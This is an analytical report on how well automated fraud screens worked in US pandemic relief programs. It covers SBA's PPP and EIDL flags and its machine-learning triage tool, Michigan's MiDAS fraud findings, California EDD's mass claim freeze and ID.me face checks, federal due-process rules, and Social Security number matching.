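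Flagged PPP loans totaled 3.7 million, about a third of the program's loans. The 1.7 million that the retroactive screen did not flag were probably mostly 2021 loans whose alerts lenders had cleared. If so, about ten flagged loans went ahead for every application that the 2021 screen stopped.

| PPP loans | Number | Share of flagged loans |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by June 2023 | 3.7 million | 100% |
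| Referred to the inspector general as likely fraud by June 2023 | 188,000 ($6.7 billion) | 5% |
| Referrals SBA expected once its reviews were complete | 223,000 ($7.4 billion) | 6% |
| Referrals with a complete case memo and documents, as of August 2024 | 54,000 | 1.5% |

The last row comes from what SBA officials told GAO. They also said SBA had sent about 77,000 other loans for further internal review. The two groups total 131,000 loans, fewer than the 188,000 that SBA had reported as referred a year earlier. The most likely explanation is that the earlier total included referrals with much less evidence behind them.

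### Why 5 percent is not the screen's precision

The 5 percent is at best a rough guide to the precision of the PPP screen. Many of the rules tested eligibility, so a flag for a debarred owner can be correct even if the owner never lied. Counting those flags as failures understates the screen's precision.

Eligibility flags can also become outdated when the rules change. SBA's inspector general had found 57,473 first-round loans that matched a Do Not Pay list. In March 2021, SBA stopped excluding owners who had defaulted on federal student loans, so 31,115 of those matches, more than half, were no longer a reason to hold a loan, though the matches had been accurate.

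Reviewers also made mistakes. Each time a reviewer accepted a forged payroll record, a correct flag looked like a false positive, which makes the 5 percent figure too low. SBA referred cases to investigators on suspicion, so some referrals may have been wrong, which would make the figure too high. Some referrals also didn't begin with the 19 rules. From March 2021, SBA's loan review contractor also looked for suspicious links among borrowers, loans and lenders, and it found 2,800 possible fraud networks with almost $2 billion in loans.

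Griffin and colleagues found about 1.4 million suspicious PPP loans. Even if every one of them was fraudulent and SBA had flagged them all, the precision of its flags would have been 38 percent. Precision could have been higher because the indicators missed some fraud, but the estimate suggests that most flagged borrowers had not committed fraud.

If SBA's referrals were right, the screen flagged about 31 percent of the borrowers who were not fraudulent. No agency could investigate that many people individually before paying them. The share of fraud that the screen missed is harder to estimate because SBA did not publish separate review results for loans without flags. It reviewed some loans at random, but combined those results with the reviews that flags had prompted.

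### The machine learning tool

In November 2020, SBA and its contractor began using a machine learning tool, mainly to shorten the queue for manual review. The tool picked out flagged loans that looked low-risk, and the contractor could then recommend that SBA forgive them without anyone reading the file.

The contractor chose a method called a random forest, which builds many decision trees and combines their predictions. Each tree is a chain of simple questions learned from a random part of the data. The contractor trained the tool on 20,000 loans that people had already reviewed. Reviewers had marked 275 of them, or 1.4 percent, as needing further analysis. The tool used 37 pieces of information about each loan, including risk indicators from LexisNexis, a company that sells background data, and data used in the screening rules.

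The tool then sorted 129,000 loans into those that needed further analysis and those that did not. The contractor recommended about 92,000 loans for forgiveness without a manual review, even though each had a fraud-related flag. If all 92,000 were among the 129,000, the tool cleared about 71 percent of the loans it sorted.

The training data included only 275 loans that needed further analysis, a small number to learn from. A tool that cleared every loan would have classified 98.6 percent of the training loans correctly while catching none of the 275, so the share of these loans caught is a more useful measure than overall accuracy. But 275 examples are too few to measure that share well. If the contractor had set aside a fifth of the loans for testing, only about 55 of them would have needed further analysis. If the tool had caught 44 of the 55, its true catch rate could plausibly have been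 anywhere from 68 to 88 percent. GAO described how the contractor built the tool but gave no catch rate for it.

The direct cost of clearing the 92,000 loans was probably modest. If loans needing further analysis were as common among them as in the training data, there were about 1,265, worth $87 million at PPP's average loan size. The actual figure should be lower, because the tool should have done better than chance. The benefit was also modest, since 280 reviewers could have read all 92,000 files in about 16 working days.

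A more serious weakness is that the tool learned from earlier reviewers' decisions. If those reviewers had accepted forged documents, the tool would have learned that similar loans were safe, and nothing in its training could have corrected the mistake. GAO was also concerned that some combinations of hold codes no longer led to a review, which cast doubt on whether those codes had ever been useful.

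SBA also planned to use machine learning to decide which loans to review first. But it gave no priority to the Do Not Pay matches that its inspector general had reported, so those loans went through the same process as low-risk ones.

SBA described the tool as doing more than this. In its 2023 report, it listed machine learning among its new PPP controls and wrote that all loans made under the Biden administration had "this level of screening" before payment. GAO found that SBA had used the tool only on loans that lenders had already paid. SBA screened new applications in 2021 with the rules and data matches, but not with machine learning. SBA also said the tool, along with others, had helped block millions of ineligible PPP applications, although it had counted only 174,000 PPP applications stopped in 2021. Nearly all the applications that SBA blocked were for EIDL, where it did not use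 the tool.

SBA officials later told GAO that the agency had never used AI and that they no longer considered the tool to be AI, although federal law defines machine learning as a type of AI. SBA therefore left the tool off the list of AI systems that agencies had to report at the time.

### EIDL: millions blocked, few cases to investigate

SBA screened 36.7 million EIDL applicants and blocked 21.1 million, or 57 percent. It judged 2.46 million of the blocked applications, about 12 percent, to be likely fraud. The rest included duplicates and applicants who did not qualify. SBA may have caused some of the duplicates when it asked more than 90,000 people to apply again in 2020. Its 2023 report contains no estimate of how many eligible businesses it blocked by mistake.

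SBA also referred 520,000 EIDL loans and advances, worth $28 billion, that it had already paid. Including the blocked applications, it referred 2.98 million cases, or 99 percent of the 3 million flags it reported. The EIDL screen was almost certainly not 20 times as precise as the PPP screen, so SBA had either counted EIDL flags only after clearing the weak ones or referred nearly everything it flagged.

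SBA seems to have done too little sorting before it sent referrals to its inspector general. Officials in the inspector general's office told GAO that about 2 million of the roughly 3 million referrals were of no use to investigators. Some lacked basic information, and others were duplicates or contained errors. SBA sent many of them in spreadsheets, and it had never agreed with the inspector general's office on what a referral should include. PPP referrals worked better because SBA submitted each one on a form that required certain details.

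The inspector general's office had far more good referrals than it could investigate. In March 2023, it had more than 80,000 actionable leads and 550 open cases across PPP and EIDL. SBA would have helped investigators more by ranking its strongest few thousand referrals than by sending another million.

SBA tested its EIDL result against repayment records. It expected 85.6 percent of the loan portfolio to produce at least one payment and assumed that another 8.1 percent would go unpaid for ordinary reasons, such as a business closing. That left 6.3 percent, or about $24 billion, close to the $28 billion that SBA had referred. The similar totals are some evidence that SBA's figure was about right, but the comparison depends on the assumed 8.1 percent. It also does not show that the loans SBA referred were the ones that went unpaid, which SBA could have tested by comparing the two lists loan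 by loan.

SBA still made some improper payments after it began using tax records in April 2021. Its inspector general reviewed ten EIDL payments approved after the change and found that four should not have been made, because the tax records did not prove that the business had existed in time to qualify. Two of the ten showed signs of fraud. The sample is small, but SBA had the records by then, so the errors were in how staff used them.

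A larger audit sampled 278 EIDL loans and grants to people on Do Not Pay lists. The auditors found no flags for those matches in SBA's system and no sign that loan officers had tried to resolve them. For some of the lists, SBA had relied on credit reports and applicants' own statements. In total, it paid $145.2 million to potentially ineligible applicants who matched records of deaths, debarment or unpaid child support.

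### How reviewers cleared the flags

In 2024, SBA's inspector general tested whether reviewers had been right to clear PPP flags. Its auditors randomly sampled 176 of the 25,634 first-round loans that still had a relevant Do Not Pay match. They agreed with SBA's decision on 84 and found that it had cleared the other 92 without good reason. In 49 of those cases, SBA had relied on general memos that did not mention the Do Not Pay match, and in the rest the file did not contain enough evidence to support the decision.

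The auditors estimated from the sample that SBA had forgiven 12,234 of these loans, worth more than $1.4 billion, without establishing that the borrowers were eligible. Some of those borrowers may have been eligible, but the result weakens any argument that treats a cleared flag as proof of an honest borrower, including SBA's case for its low fraud estimate. Do Not Pay matches are also among the easier flags to check, since a person is either on a debarment list or not.

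SBA missed a chance to stop some of these loans before the money went out. The inspector general had warned it about 9,013 matched loans that lenders had approved but not fully paid out. Most were no longer at issue after the student loan change or because SBA canceled them, but 1,799 remained. SBA planned to review a loan only when the borrower asked for forgiveness, which a borrower could do only after spending the money. Lenders therefore paid out the $89 million while the matches were unresolved.

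SBA switched to reviewing loans in order of risk in June 2021, but it accepted that many reviews would happen after forgiveness. Officials argued that reviewing loans after forgiveness did not increase SBA's exposure, because SBA guaranteed them in full. They were right about loans that lenders had already paid out, but they overlooked the difference between a borrower who still owes the money and one whose debt SBA has forgiven and must try to reinstate.

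Lenders also reported suspicious loans that SBA was slow to flag. In August 2023, SBA asked PPP lenders to list the loans they suspected, and they named 191,252, worth $8.8 billion. SBA's procedures called for marking each loan with hold code 50, which blocks forgiveness until someone reviews the loan. According to SBA OIG's *SBA's Use of Hold Codes for Potentially Fraudulent PPP Loans* (2025), SBA had not put the code on 45,761 of the loans and had forgiven 17,269 of those, worth $1.2 billion.

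SBA officials said they first wanted to confirm that the lenders still suspected these loans. That was reasonable, because a lender might have investigated a loan and cleared it, but SBA never contacted the lenders. The inspector general had independently identified 31,329 of the unflagged loans as potentially fraudulent. SBA staff had left another 7,672 reported loans off their master list while working through more than 4,000 emails from lenders.

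Other flags stayed open for years. In May 2024, 37,938 forgiven PPP loans worth about $4.6 billion still had an open hold code 70, which SBA uses when it suspects, after forgiving a loan, that the borrower did not qualify (SBA OIG 2025).

The problem also occurred outside the emergency. Coleman (2026), in *SBA to Review Loans Approved from August 2023 through December 2024*, reported that SBA did not document 38 percent of the eligibility error codes it cleared in its ordinary 7(a) loan program during those months. The 7(a) program makes far fewer loans than PPP did, so the volume of applications in 2020 and 2021 cannot fully explain the problem.

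### Screening the same borrowers again

In 2026, SBA began to act against large numbers of borrowers suspected of fraud. In January it suspended 6,900 borrowers in Minnesota with 7,900 loans, nearly 5 percent of all PPP and EIDL loans in the state, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *What we know about claims of SBA fraud in Minnesota* (2026). The next month it suspended 111,620 borrowers in California. Suspended borrowers cannot get new small business or disaster loans or take part in SBA's contracting program for disadvantaged firms, according to SBA (2026).

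In April 2026, SBA sent 562,000 overdue loans worth $22.2 billion to the Treasury for collection (SBA 2026). It had flagged these loans for suspected fraud under the previous administration, and its inspector general had investigated fewer than 1,000 of the borrowers. A flagged loan is more suspicious if it is overdue, but honest businesses that failed also stopped paying. About three in ten honest PPP borrowers may have had a flag.

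SBA then expanded its use of software from Palantir, a data analysis company. SBA (2026) announced in July that the software would use AI to help staff search large datasets for anomalies and signs of organized schemes. By then SBA had suspended about 155,000 borrowers in five states. By mid-September, the total was 870,000, or about 6.5 percent of the 13.4 million PPP and EIDL recipients GAO has counted.

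At 20 files a day each, 280 reviewers would have needed about 128 working days to read the 715,000 files added in those two months. SBA therefore probably relied on software or on flags from earlier years for most of the files. The earlier mistakes matter in either case, because the old data included wrongly cleared loans and referrals with missing or incorrect details.

SBA's February, April and July announcements don't give an error rate or explain how the agency decided which borrowers to suspend. If 5 percent of the 870,000 suspensions were mistakes, 43,500 borrowers could be wrongly refused a loan after a flood or a fire. SBA could usually estimate the real rate to within five percentage points by fully investigating 400 suspended borrowers chosen at random.

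Identity theft adds another kind of mistake, because SBA's records may list the victim as the borrower when a thief took out a loan in their name. SBA has a process for clearing victims, but people who do not know about the loan have no reason to use it until they receive a demand letter or apply for a loan themselves.

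## How well did the automated screens for unemployment claims work?

States' automated screens stopped many fraudulent unemployment claims, but they also cut off many people who were owed benefits. California and Michigan both treated warning signs as proof of fraud. When California froze more than a million claims at the end of 2020, over half of the people it told to prove their identity were legitimate. Michigan had made a worse mistake before the pandemic, when it let software issue fraud findings that were mostly wrong.

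### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in 2013. Until August 2015, the software could decide whether people qualified for benefits and whether they had committed fraud without an employee looking at the case. Some innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). State auditors found that the agency did not properly explain to people why it had accused them.

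The state later reviewed the cases. Dale (2023), who directed the agency at the time, put the system's error rate in fraud findings at 93 percent. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part and overturned 47.5 percent of those reviewed, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Staff involvement therefore gave little protection against wrong findings, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

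Employers report wages by the quarter, and 72 percent of the reversals involved the agency averaging those wages across the weeks of the quarter. For example, a worker might earn $1,000 a week for six weeks, lose the job and claim benefits for the rest of the quarter. Averaged over 13 weeks, the $6,000 comes to $462 a week, so the worker seems to have hidden earnings while claiming benefits. The wage records were accurate, but they did not show which weeks the person had worked.

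If the unreviewed cases had the same reversal rate, Michigan wrongly found fraud in at least 32,000 cases. Bridge Michigan gives a figure of 40,000 people with valid claims, which may include people the system accused of being overpaid but not of committing fraud. In 2022 the state spent $20 million to settle a class action, or about $500 for each of the 40,000.

Claimants could appeal, but the appeals system could not keep up. The backlog peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, and judges sided with the agency in only 21 percent of non-fraud cases, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

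During the pandemic, Michigan's unemployment agency made the opposite mistake. It removed fraud controls from MiDAS, Bridge Michigan reports. It paid more than $245 million on ineligible claims between January 2020 and October 2022, including claims by people in prison, according to Michigan Public's *Final UIA audit finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023).

### California before the freeze

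When the pandemic began, identity checks at California's Employment Development Department (EDD), which runs the state's unemployment program, were slow and caught little. Its computers compared each claim with Social Security, driver's license and wage records. A small mismatch, such as a middle initial in place of a full middle name, could send a claim to manual review, as happened to about 40 percent of claims overall.

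Staff at California's Employment Development Department (EDD) could review about 2,000 claims a day, but an average of 24,000 a day arrived from May to July 2020. The backlog reached 1.7 million claims in September, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2022-23 Budget*. A team appointed by the governor found that EDD staff uncovered one fraudulent claim for every 500 they flagged for closer review.

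The California State Auditor's *Significant Weaknesses in EDD's Approach to Fraud Prevention Have Led to Billions* (2021) found that the state's Employment Development Department (EDD) paid about $10.4 billion from March to December 2020 on 597,000 claims that may have been fraudulent because it could not confirm the claimant's identity. One reason was that from April to August, EDD tried to speed up payments by lifting the hold on some claims with identity problems. Managers wrongly believed that another safeguard would stop the fraudulent ones.

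That mistake produced rare evidence of whom the hold would have stopped. EDD paid about 170,000 of these claims and later confirmed the claimant's identity on 93,000 of them, or 55 percent. The other 77,000 claims received two-thirds of the money, about $1 billion of $1.5 billion. Most of them received only backdated benefits, and one received almost $22,000 that way. The hold would have delayed payment on the 93,000 confirmed claims, but it would also have protected most of the money.

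Other checks were more precise, but EDD used them late or only in part. In September 2020 it listed 26,000 addresses with suspicious numbers of claims and blocked payments at only 10,000. The address with the most claims had more than 1,700. At one address it did not block, EDD could not verify the claimants on more than 70 of 80-odd claims, yet it had paid over $300,000 on 12 that its tools had missed.

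EDD also compared its claimants with employers' records of new hires and wages. The comparison produced 840,000 matches between March and November, each suggesting that someone was working while claiming benefits or that a thief had used a worker's name. Staff handled the matches on paper and had finished 113,000 by the end of November. Payments on the remaining matches usually continued while they were pending.

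EDD also paid about $810 million to 45,000 claimants who were in prison, or about $18,000 each, according to the California State Auditor (2021). By 2016, 35 states were comparing claims with state prison records, but California was not. A prison match is unusually strong evidence because the named claimant was not available for work, whether the prisoner filed the claim or a thief used the prisoner's name. If the match is correct, a reviewer has little left to decide.

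### Freezing more than a million claims

In December 2020 EDD hired Pondera, a fraud-detection business owned by Thomson Reuters, to score for fraud the claims it had accepted before introducing a new identity check that October. EDD stopped payment on the flagged claims and sent the first notices afterward, on January 6.

Official accounts give different totals because they count different groups.

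| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 9.7 million | Claims scored |
| 1.4 million | Claims on which EDD stopped payment |
| Over 1.2 million | Claimants EDD asked to prove their identity |
| Over 150,000 | Claimants EDD asked about other eligibility rules |
| 1.1 million | Claimants EDD emailed instructions for the online identity check |
| 600,000 | Claims among the 1.1 million that EDD confirmed as legitimate |

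The first four figures come from a January letter from California EDD (2021) to the state auditor. The 1.1 million matches a February letter from California EDD (2021) to a state legislator, which said claimants had opened 635,040 emails with instructions for the check and left 450,543 unopened, a total of 1,085,583. EDD has not explained the gap of roughly 100,000 between the people it needed to identify and the people it emailed. CBS News' *1.4 Million Virus Unemployment Claims Suspended In California* gives a larger figure of 3.5 million potentially fraudulent claims, which also counts nearly 2 million that EDD had already disqualified.

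Since 600,000 of the 1.1 million claims were legitimate, the tool's precision in detecting identity fraud was at most 45 percent, and it may have been much lower. In early 2021 only 67,000 of the claims were known or suspected fraud, according to Pacific Coast Business Times, and hundreds of thousands of claimants had not responded.

Even so, the tool was probably better at finding fraud than SBA's screen for PPP loans. It wrongly flagged about 6 percent of all the claims it scored, while the PPP screen flagged about 31 percent of borrowers who were not fraudulent. California's flags did more harm because EDD's response to them cut off people's weekly income, whereas most PPP borrowers flagged in 2020 already had their money. Californians with legitimate claims went without that income for several weeks, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office's *Improving California's Unemployment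 Insurance Program* (2022).

The identity check could not handle that many people at once. EDD first gave them 10 days to prove who they were and then extended the deadline to 30 days, ABC7 reported. Some waited hours for a video interview, according to KQED, and advocates resorted to sending in paper forms. Once a claimant passed, EDD usually restored payments in two or three days, or in seven to ten days if the name or birth date differed from the one on the claim.

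EDD could have warned people before suspending their claims. *Legislative Oversight of Ongoing Challenges at EDD* (California Legislative Analyst's Office, 2021) suggested giving them three weeks to verify. At an average benefit of $282 a week plus the $300 federal supplement, three more weeks of payments on the 500,000 unconfirmed claims would have cost about $870 million. The 600,000 legitimate claimants would have received about $1 billion on time. Both amounts are upper limits, since many of these people had already stopped claiming. EDD had a score for every claim, so it could also have frozen the most suspicious ones immediately and given everyone else notice.

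The state auditor criticized EDD for acting too late. EDD flagged these claimants four months after it noticed a surge in fraudulent PUA claims, and by then it had paid them $19.5 billion. Both criticisms can be right, since an earlier screen would have stopped more thieves before they were paid, and a warning would have spared honest claimants.

### Why a missing reply does not prove fraud

The state auditor found that when claimants did not answer EDD's identity request, EDD assumed it had deterred a thief. Thieves often cannot produce documents, so not answering is some evidence of fraud, but EDD did not know how many of the people who didn't answer were honest.

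By February 16, 2021, EDD had cleared 415,848 people whose claims it had frozen, while about 684,000 had not verified their identities. The final count was 600,000 legitimate claims, which means that about 184,000 of the unverified people, or 27 percent, later proved that they were real. If EDD had counted all unverified claims as fraud in February, it would have wrongly included theirs.

Other claimants may have been honest but never replied. Many had used up their benefits, so they had no reason to go through an identity check. Some had tried to send documents and given up. At the height of the crisis, each EDD field office had an estimated 450 pounds of unopened mail, and fewer than 1 percent of callers reached an employee.

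During this period EDD disqualified 3.4 million claims, about one in four, on the grounds that claimants had not sent information it asked for, usually identity documents. Some had sent the documents, but EDD had not processed them. About 200,000 people appealed, and the appeals board overturned EDD's decision 78 percent of the time. People who appealed probably had stronger cases than those who didn't, so the 78 percent rate doesn't apply to all disqualified claims. The California Legislative Analyst's Office estimates that EDD wrongly denied about 1 million workers in all and paid roughly 5 million late.

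The 3.4 million disqualified claims must include many of the 2.2 million that the state auditor counted as unverified, among them the 597,000 claims behind the $10.4 billion in possible fraud. Some of the same people appear in one official report as suspected of fraud and in another as workers whom the state may have wrongly denied. Nobody has sampled the group to find out how many committed fraud and how many were wrongly denied. State legislators were slow to see the problem because EDD's reports to them listed only 705,000 denials and left out those made on procedural grounds.

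EDD made the same assumption about bank accounts. In September 2020 it had Bank of America freeze 344,000 benefit debit cards, with no plan for unfreezing legitimate claimants' cards. By February about 16,000 cardholders, or 5 percent, had confirmed their identity, and EDD said it suspected all the others were fraudulent. The low response suggests this list contained more fraud than the December one. But EDD had also been slow to acknowledge its part in the freeze, so some cardholders may not have known whom to ask.

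This problem also affects estimates of total fraud. EDD put suspected fraud in California's ordinary state benefits at $1.3 billion, counting claimants who had not confirmed their identity. The California Legislative Analyst's Office, using the findings of the governor's team, estimated as little as $100 million. The dispute matters less for PUA, which was much easier to defraud and where EDD suspected $18.7 billion in fraud.

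EDD credits the Thomson Reuters tool with preventing 703,378 fraudulent claims in 2020, worth $6.1 billion, but doesn't explain how it counted them (California EDD's *Fraud Tools Assessment*). The tool stopped 1.4 million claims, of which 600,000 were legitimate. EDD's count is close to the remaining 800,000, so it probably includes many claims from people who never replied.

State law now requires EDD to assess its fraud tools every year. Its reports describe the right test, a table comparing the tool's flags with EDD's final decision on each claim, but don't include the results. In January 2022 EDD adjusted the tool's rules to affect fewer legitimate claimants.

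### Checking a face against a document

California introduced an identity check through the company ID.me in October 2020. A claimant uploads a document such as a driver's license and takes a selfie, and software checks whether the two faces match. Anyone who fails the automated steps can join a live video interview with an ID.me employee, called a "trusted referee", who examines the documents. A person who passes can then file a claim.

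The check verifies a claimant's identity but not their eligibility. It is meant to stop a thief who has someone's Social Security number but cannot present their license or a matching face.

It also let EDD send fewer claims to manual review, so it could speed up payment as well as delay it. The results below cover everyone who started the process in California. ID.me supplied the figures in the first column, and the fraud estimate in all three columns relies on its own monitoring.

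| | All users, October 2020 to December 2022 | Unemployment, January to November 2023 | Disability, January to November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 7,819,761 | 692,944 | 665,572 |
| Verified | 52% | 69% | 80% |
| Unsuccessful | 34% | 23% | 14% |
| Gave up | 14% | 7% | 5% |
| Estimated frauds | 2,638,764 | 78,247 | 7,813 |
| Frauds as a share of unsuccessful users | 101% | 49% | 8% |

The estimate for the pandemic years is larger than the number of people who failed, so it could be right only if all of them were fraudsters and some of those who gave up were too. The 2023 figures, from California EDD's *Fraud Tools Assessment* for that year, are more plausible. About half of the unemployment claimants who failed were suspected of fraud, compared with only one in twelve of the disability claimants who failed.

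In 2023, 12 percent of everyone who started ID.me's identity check for unemployment insurance failed it without ID.me suspecting them of fraud. The share in disability insurance was nearly the same, 13 percent, although the two programs had very different amounts of fraud. Some of these people probably tried again or proved their identity to EDD staff another way, so they did not all lose benefits. But about one honest applicant in eight seems to have had trouble with the online check even after the pandemic rush was over.

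Nearly a fifth of the unemployment claimants who passed the check in 2023 did so through a video interview. Without the interview, the check would have rejected 88,728 more claimants. Yet 77 percent of those who failed never tried the interview. Thieves have reason to avoid one, but so do people with slow internet, and parts of California lack broadband fast enough for live video. The average wait for an interview was 75.6 minutes in early 2022, though EDD later reported that it had fallen to three minutes.

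Evidence on how much fraud the checks prevented is weak. New PUA claims in California fell sharply after September 2020 and kept falling once ID.me was in place. But the drop began when EDD stopped automatically backdating PUA claims in early September, which made a false claim worth thousands of dollars less. The state auditor thought ending backdating might have deterred fraudulent claims but could not establish a direct link.

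Of the 53 state agencies, 24 hired contractors that used face recognition, and 22 of those said it had reduced improper payments, according to the U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *ETA and States Need to Ensure the Use of Identity Verification Service* (2023). The agencies were judging tools they had chosen themselves. A stronger test would compare error rates in states that adopted the checks at different times, though the Labor Department's samples could supply those rates only for ordinary benefits, not PUA.

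### Who fails the face check

Face-matching software can reject the right person or accept the wrong one. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that tests such software, found that the best algorithms wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5 percent of genuine matches and others more than 10 percent. At those rates, the software would wrongly reject fewer than 5,000 or more than 100,000 of a million honest claimants, depending on the supplier.

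Wrongful rejections in face matching were often more common among women and younger people. With good photographs, rejection rates were higher for Asian and American Indian faces, and with poor ones, for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. In 2022 NIST traced much of this gap to bad photography, such as underexposed pictures of people with dark skin. Better cameras would help, but claimants take their own pictures, often on old phones.

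When NIST tested facial recognition algorithms that developers had submitted, false acceptances were more common for Asian and Black faces than for white ones when the software compared two photographs, even good ones. A thief claiming unemployment insurance could therefore pass more easily as an Asian or Black victim. The tests did not measure the error rate of any state's system.

Oregon paused its automated check and compared how often claimants in different demographic groups completed it. The rates differed, though the study could not establish why. The state responded with an outreach campaign. When the U.S. Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General asked the department whether states had tested for bias, officials did not know of any specific efforts.

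Face scans also raise privacy concerns, because a claimant can change a compromised password but not their face. Eighteen of the 24 state contracts did not specify whether ID.me would compare the selfie only with the claimant's own document or also search for it in a large collection of faces. ID.me did both, and its chief executive admitted in early 2022 that the company had run the wider searches without telling its government clients. These searches can catch one person claiming under many names, but they are more prone to error than comparisons with a single document.

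### What federal law requires

The Social Security Act requires states to use methods that reasonably ensure full payment of unemployment benefits "when due", and to offer a fair hearing to anyone whose claim they deny. In April 2021, a few months after California's freeze, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Identity Verification for Unemployment Insurance UI Claims* (2021) explained how these duties apply when a state doubts a claimant's identity.

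The state must first tell claimants what the problem is, which documents it will accept, how to send them and what happens if they don't reply. It must give claimants a reasonable deadline and, if they have a disability or limited English, another way to respond. It must then issue a written decision that gives its reasons and explains how to appeal.

Once a state has begun paying, it must presume that the claimant is eligible. It can pause payments if it has evidence of a problem, and a warning from data analysis can be enough. But it must decide whether the claimant is eligible by the end of the week after the one in which it found the problem. If it misses that deadline, it must pay until it decides.

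Under these rules, California could have used fraud scores to pause claims, but it would have had to notify claimants at once and could not have withheld payments through a 30-day verification period without reaching a decision.

The guidance also lets a state refuse future benefits to someone who doesn't respond, but the state can't rule that earlier payments were wrong without other evidence, such as a vacant address or one bank account shared by many claims. Even then, it must allow for innocent explanations, since people at a library may share an internet address and residents of a homeless shelter may share a mailing address. States can't let software make fraud determinations, which MiDAS did before August 2015.

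Workers who appeal in California get a hearing before an administrative law judge, who reviews the application and questions both sides. From 2019 to 2021, more than half of those who appealed won, compared with less than a quarter in other states. The hearing is therefore a safeguard for people who use it, but only about 6 percent of the 3.4 million claims that EDD disqualified over missing information led to an appeal.

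### What states do now

California rejected the advice of its Legislative Analyst's Office to drop the Thomson Reuters contracts after the pandemic. Nancy Farias, EDD's director, argued that people were underestimating identity theft, according to Associated Press' *Anti-unemployment fraud measures in California face scrutiny*. EDD had used the tool to screen every new claim before payment since January 2021, according to California EDD's *Fraud Deterrence and Detection Report* (2022), and it now compares claims with state prison records every month. EDD credited the tool with stopping 21,837 claims in the first 11 months of 2023, about 3 percent of its total for 2020.

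Most claimants no longer have to upload a license and a selfie. In August 2025, EDD began using software from Socure that checks identity inside EDD's own website without asking for documents. It verifies about 80 percent of people within seconds, according to California EDD's *Strengthening Security and Access with Smarter Identity Verification* (2026). The others go to ID.me, and EDD staff review anyone who still can't pass. If the first 200,000 or so people verified were 80 percent of those who tried, roughly 50,000 others would have needed a slower check. EDD has not reported how many of them were paid or how long they waited.

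EDD also says it blocked $125 billion in identity-related fraud during the pandemic. That is more than two-thirds of the $181 billion it paid in benefits, so the figure probably includes claims from people who failed a check or gave up.

Other states use a mixture of private and public services. Illinois has a state sign-in system that relies on the credit bureau Experian, and Oklahoma commissioned its own from the technology company IDEMIA, according to *ID Verification* from the National Employment Law Project (NELP), a worker advocacy group. Arkansas and Hawaii use Login.gov, the federal government's shared sign-in service, and let people prove their identity in person through the Postal Service. The in-person option helps people who have documents but lack a good camera or internet connection.

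The Labor Department has since offered both methods to all states (*Announcement of Grant Opportunities and National Identity ID Verification Offering*). It has also listed fraud controls that states must use or should consider, and provided money to help pay for them (*Additional American Rescue Plan Act ARPA Funding and Support for States*, 2023).

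## Could applicants have been checked without delaying payment?

Agencies could have checked many applicants within days, but only where the government already held the right records and had permission to use them. Britain's tax authority paid nearly all furlough claims within six working days because it limited the scheme to employers already in its records. It also left out people whose claims it could not check. In the United States, SBA built checks into two grant programs it launched in 2021, and in a later test the Social Security Administration checked 662,000 past recipients in less than a week.

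### Two grant programs with checks from the start

Congress created the Shuttered Venue Operators Grant in December 2020 for theaters, concert halls and other live entertainment businesses, and the Restaurant Revitalization Fund in March 2021 for restaurants and bars. Before paying anyone, SBA compared applications with tax records, Do Not Pay and other outside databases. It also limited restaurant owners' ability to change their details after applying, which EIDL applicants had been able to do to switch to a new bank account.

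SBA referred 0.75 percent of the restaurant relief money and 0.33 percent of the venue relief money to its inspector general as likely fraud. Its leaders took these low rates as proof that early checks work. The table shows the same measure for PPP.

| | Restaurant grants | Venue grants | PPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 101,000 | 13,000 | 11.5 million |
| Average payment | $283,000 | $1.1 million | $69,000 |
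| Flagged | 8% of 118,000 applications | Under 4% of 17,600 applicants | 32% of loans |
| Payments referred as likely fraud | 720 | 17 | 223,000 (expected) |
| Share of money referred | 0.75% | 0.33% | 0.9% |

SBA's way of counting also puts PPP below 1 percent (last row), although lenders had approved two-thirds of the program's money before the automated screen existed. These rates therefore don't measure how much the built-in checks helped, which weakens SBA's case.

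The applicants were also easier to check. A concert hall has a building, ticket sales and past tax returns, so it is much harder to invent than a one-person landscaping business. They were few enough that SBA's 280 reviewers, reading 20 files a day each, could have read all 9,600 or so flagged files from both programs in under two working days. If SBA had flagged 8 percent of PPP loans, the same reviewers would have needed more than 150 working days.

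Some fraud still got through. Dieffenbach describes an Alabama woman who was sentenced to 114 months for defrauding the restaurant fund, PPP and EIDL. Another person was convicted of using falsified financial records to get more than $1 million from the venue program, for which they were ineligible.

Both programs took longer to open than PPP, which had opened in one week. SBA began taking venue applications in April 2021, more than three months after Congress created the grants, and restaurant applications in May, more than seven weeks after the law passed. SBA's 2023 report does not give the average wait between application and payment, but it notes that requests for IRS tax data often took a week or longer because staff at both agencies had to handle them. The two programs are good evidence that SBA could check a small group of applicants before paying them, but weak evidence that it could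 do so without delay.

### Asking Social Security

The test of Social Security numbers that Dieffenbach described is more relevant to the large programs. According to the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee's *Fraud Prevention Alert* (June 2025), the committee drew a random sample from 67.5 million funded applications to PPP, EIDL and the unemployment programs. It sent the Social Security Administration 662,000 names and Social Security numbers, with birth dates where it had them. The committee received only the result for each record, not the agency's own data.

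| | PPP | EIDL | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records checked | 256,000 | 256,000 | 150,000 |
| Number never issued | 1,509 | 482 | 139 |
| Wrong name | 11,476 | 5,603 | 1,852 |
| Wrong birth date | 541 | 1,803 | 439 |
| All mismatches, including a few others | 13,527 (5.3%) | 7,893 (3.1%) | 2,434 (1.6%) |

The committee based its $79 billion estimate on these mismatches, and the estimate covers about 1.4 million suspect numbers. Its published range is narrow, from $79.41 billion to $79.54 billion, but it accounts only for sampling error and not for honest people whose details failed to match.

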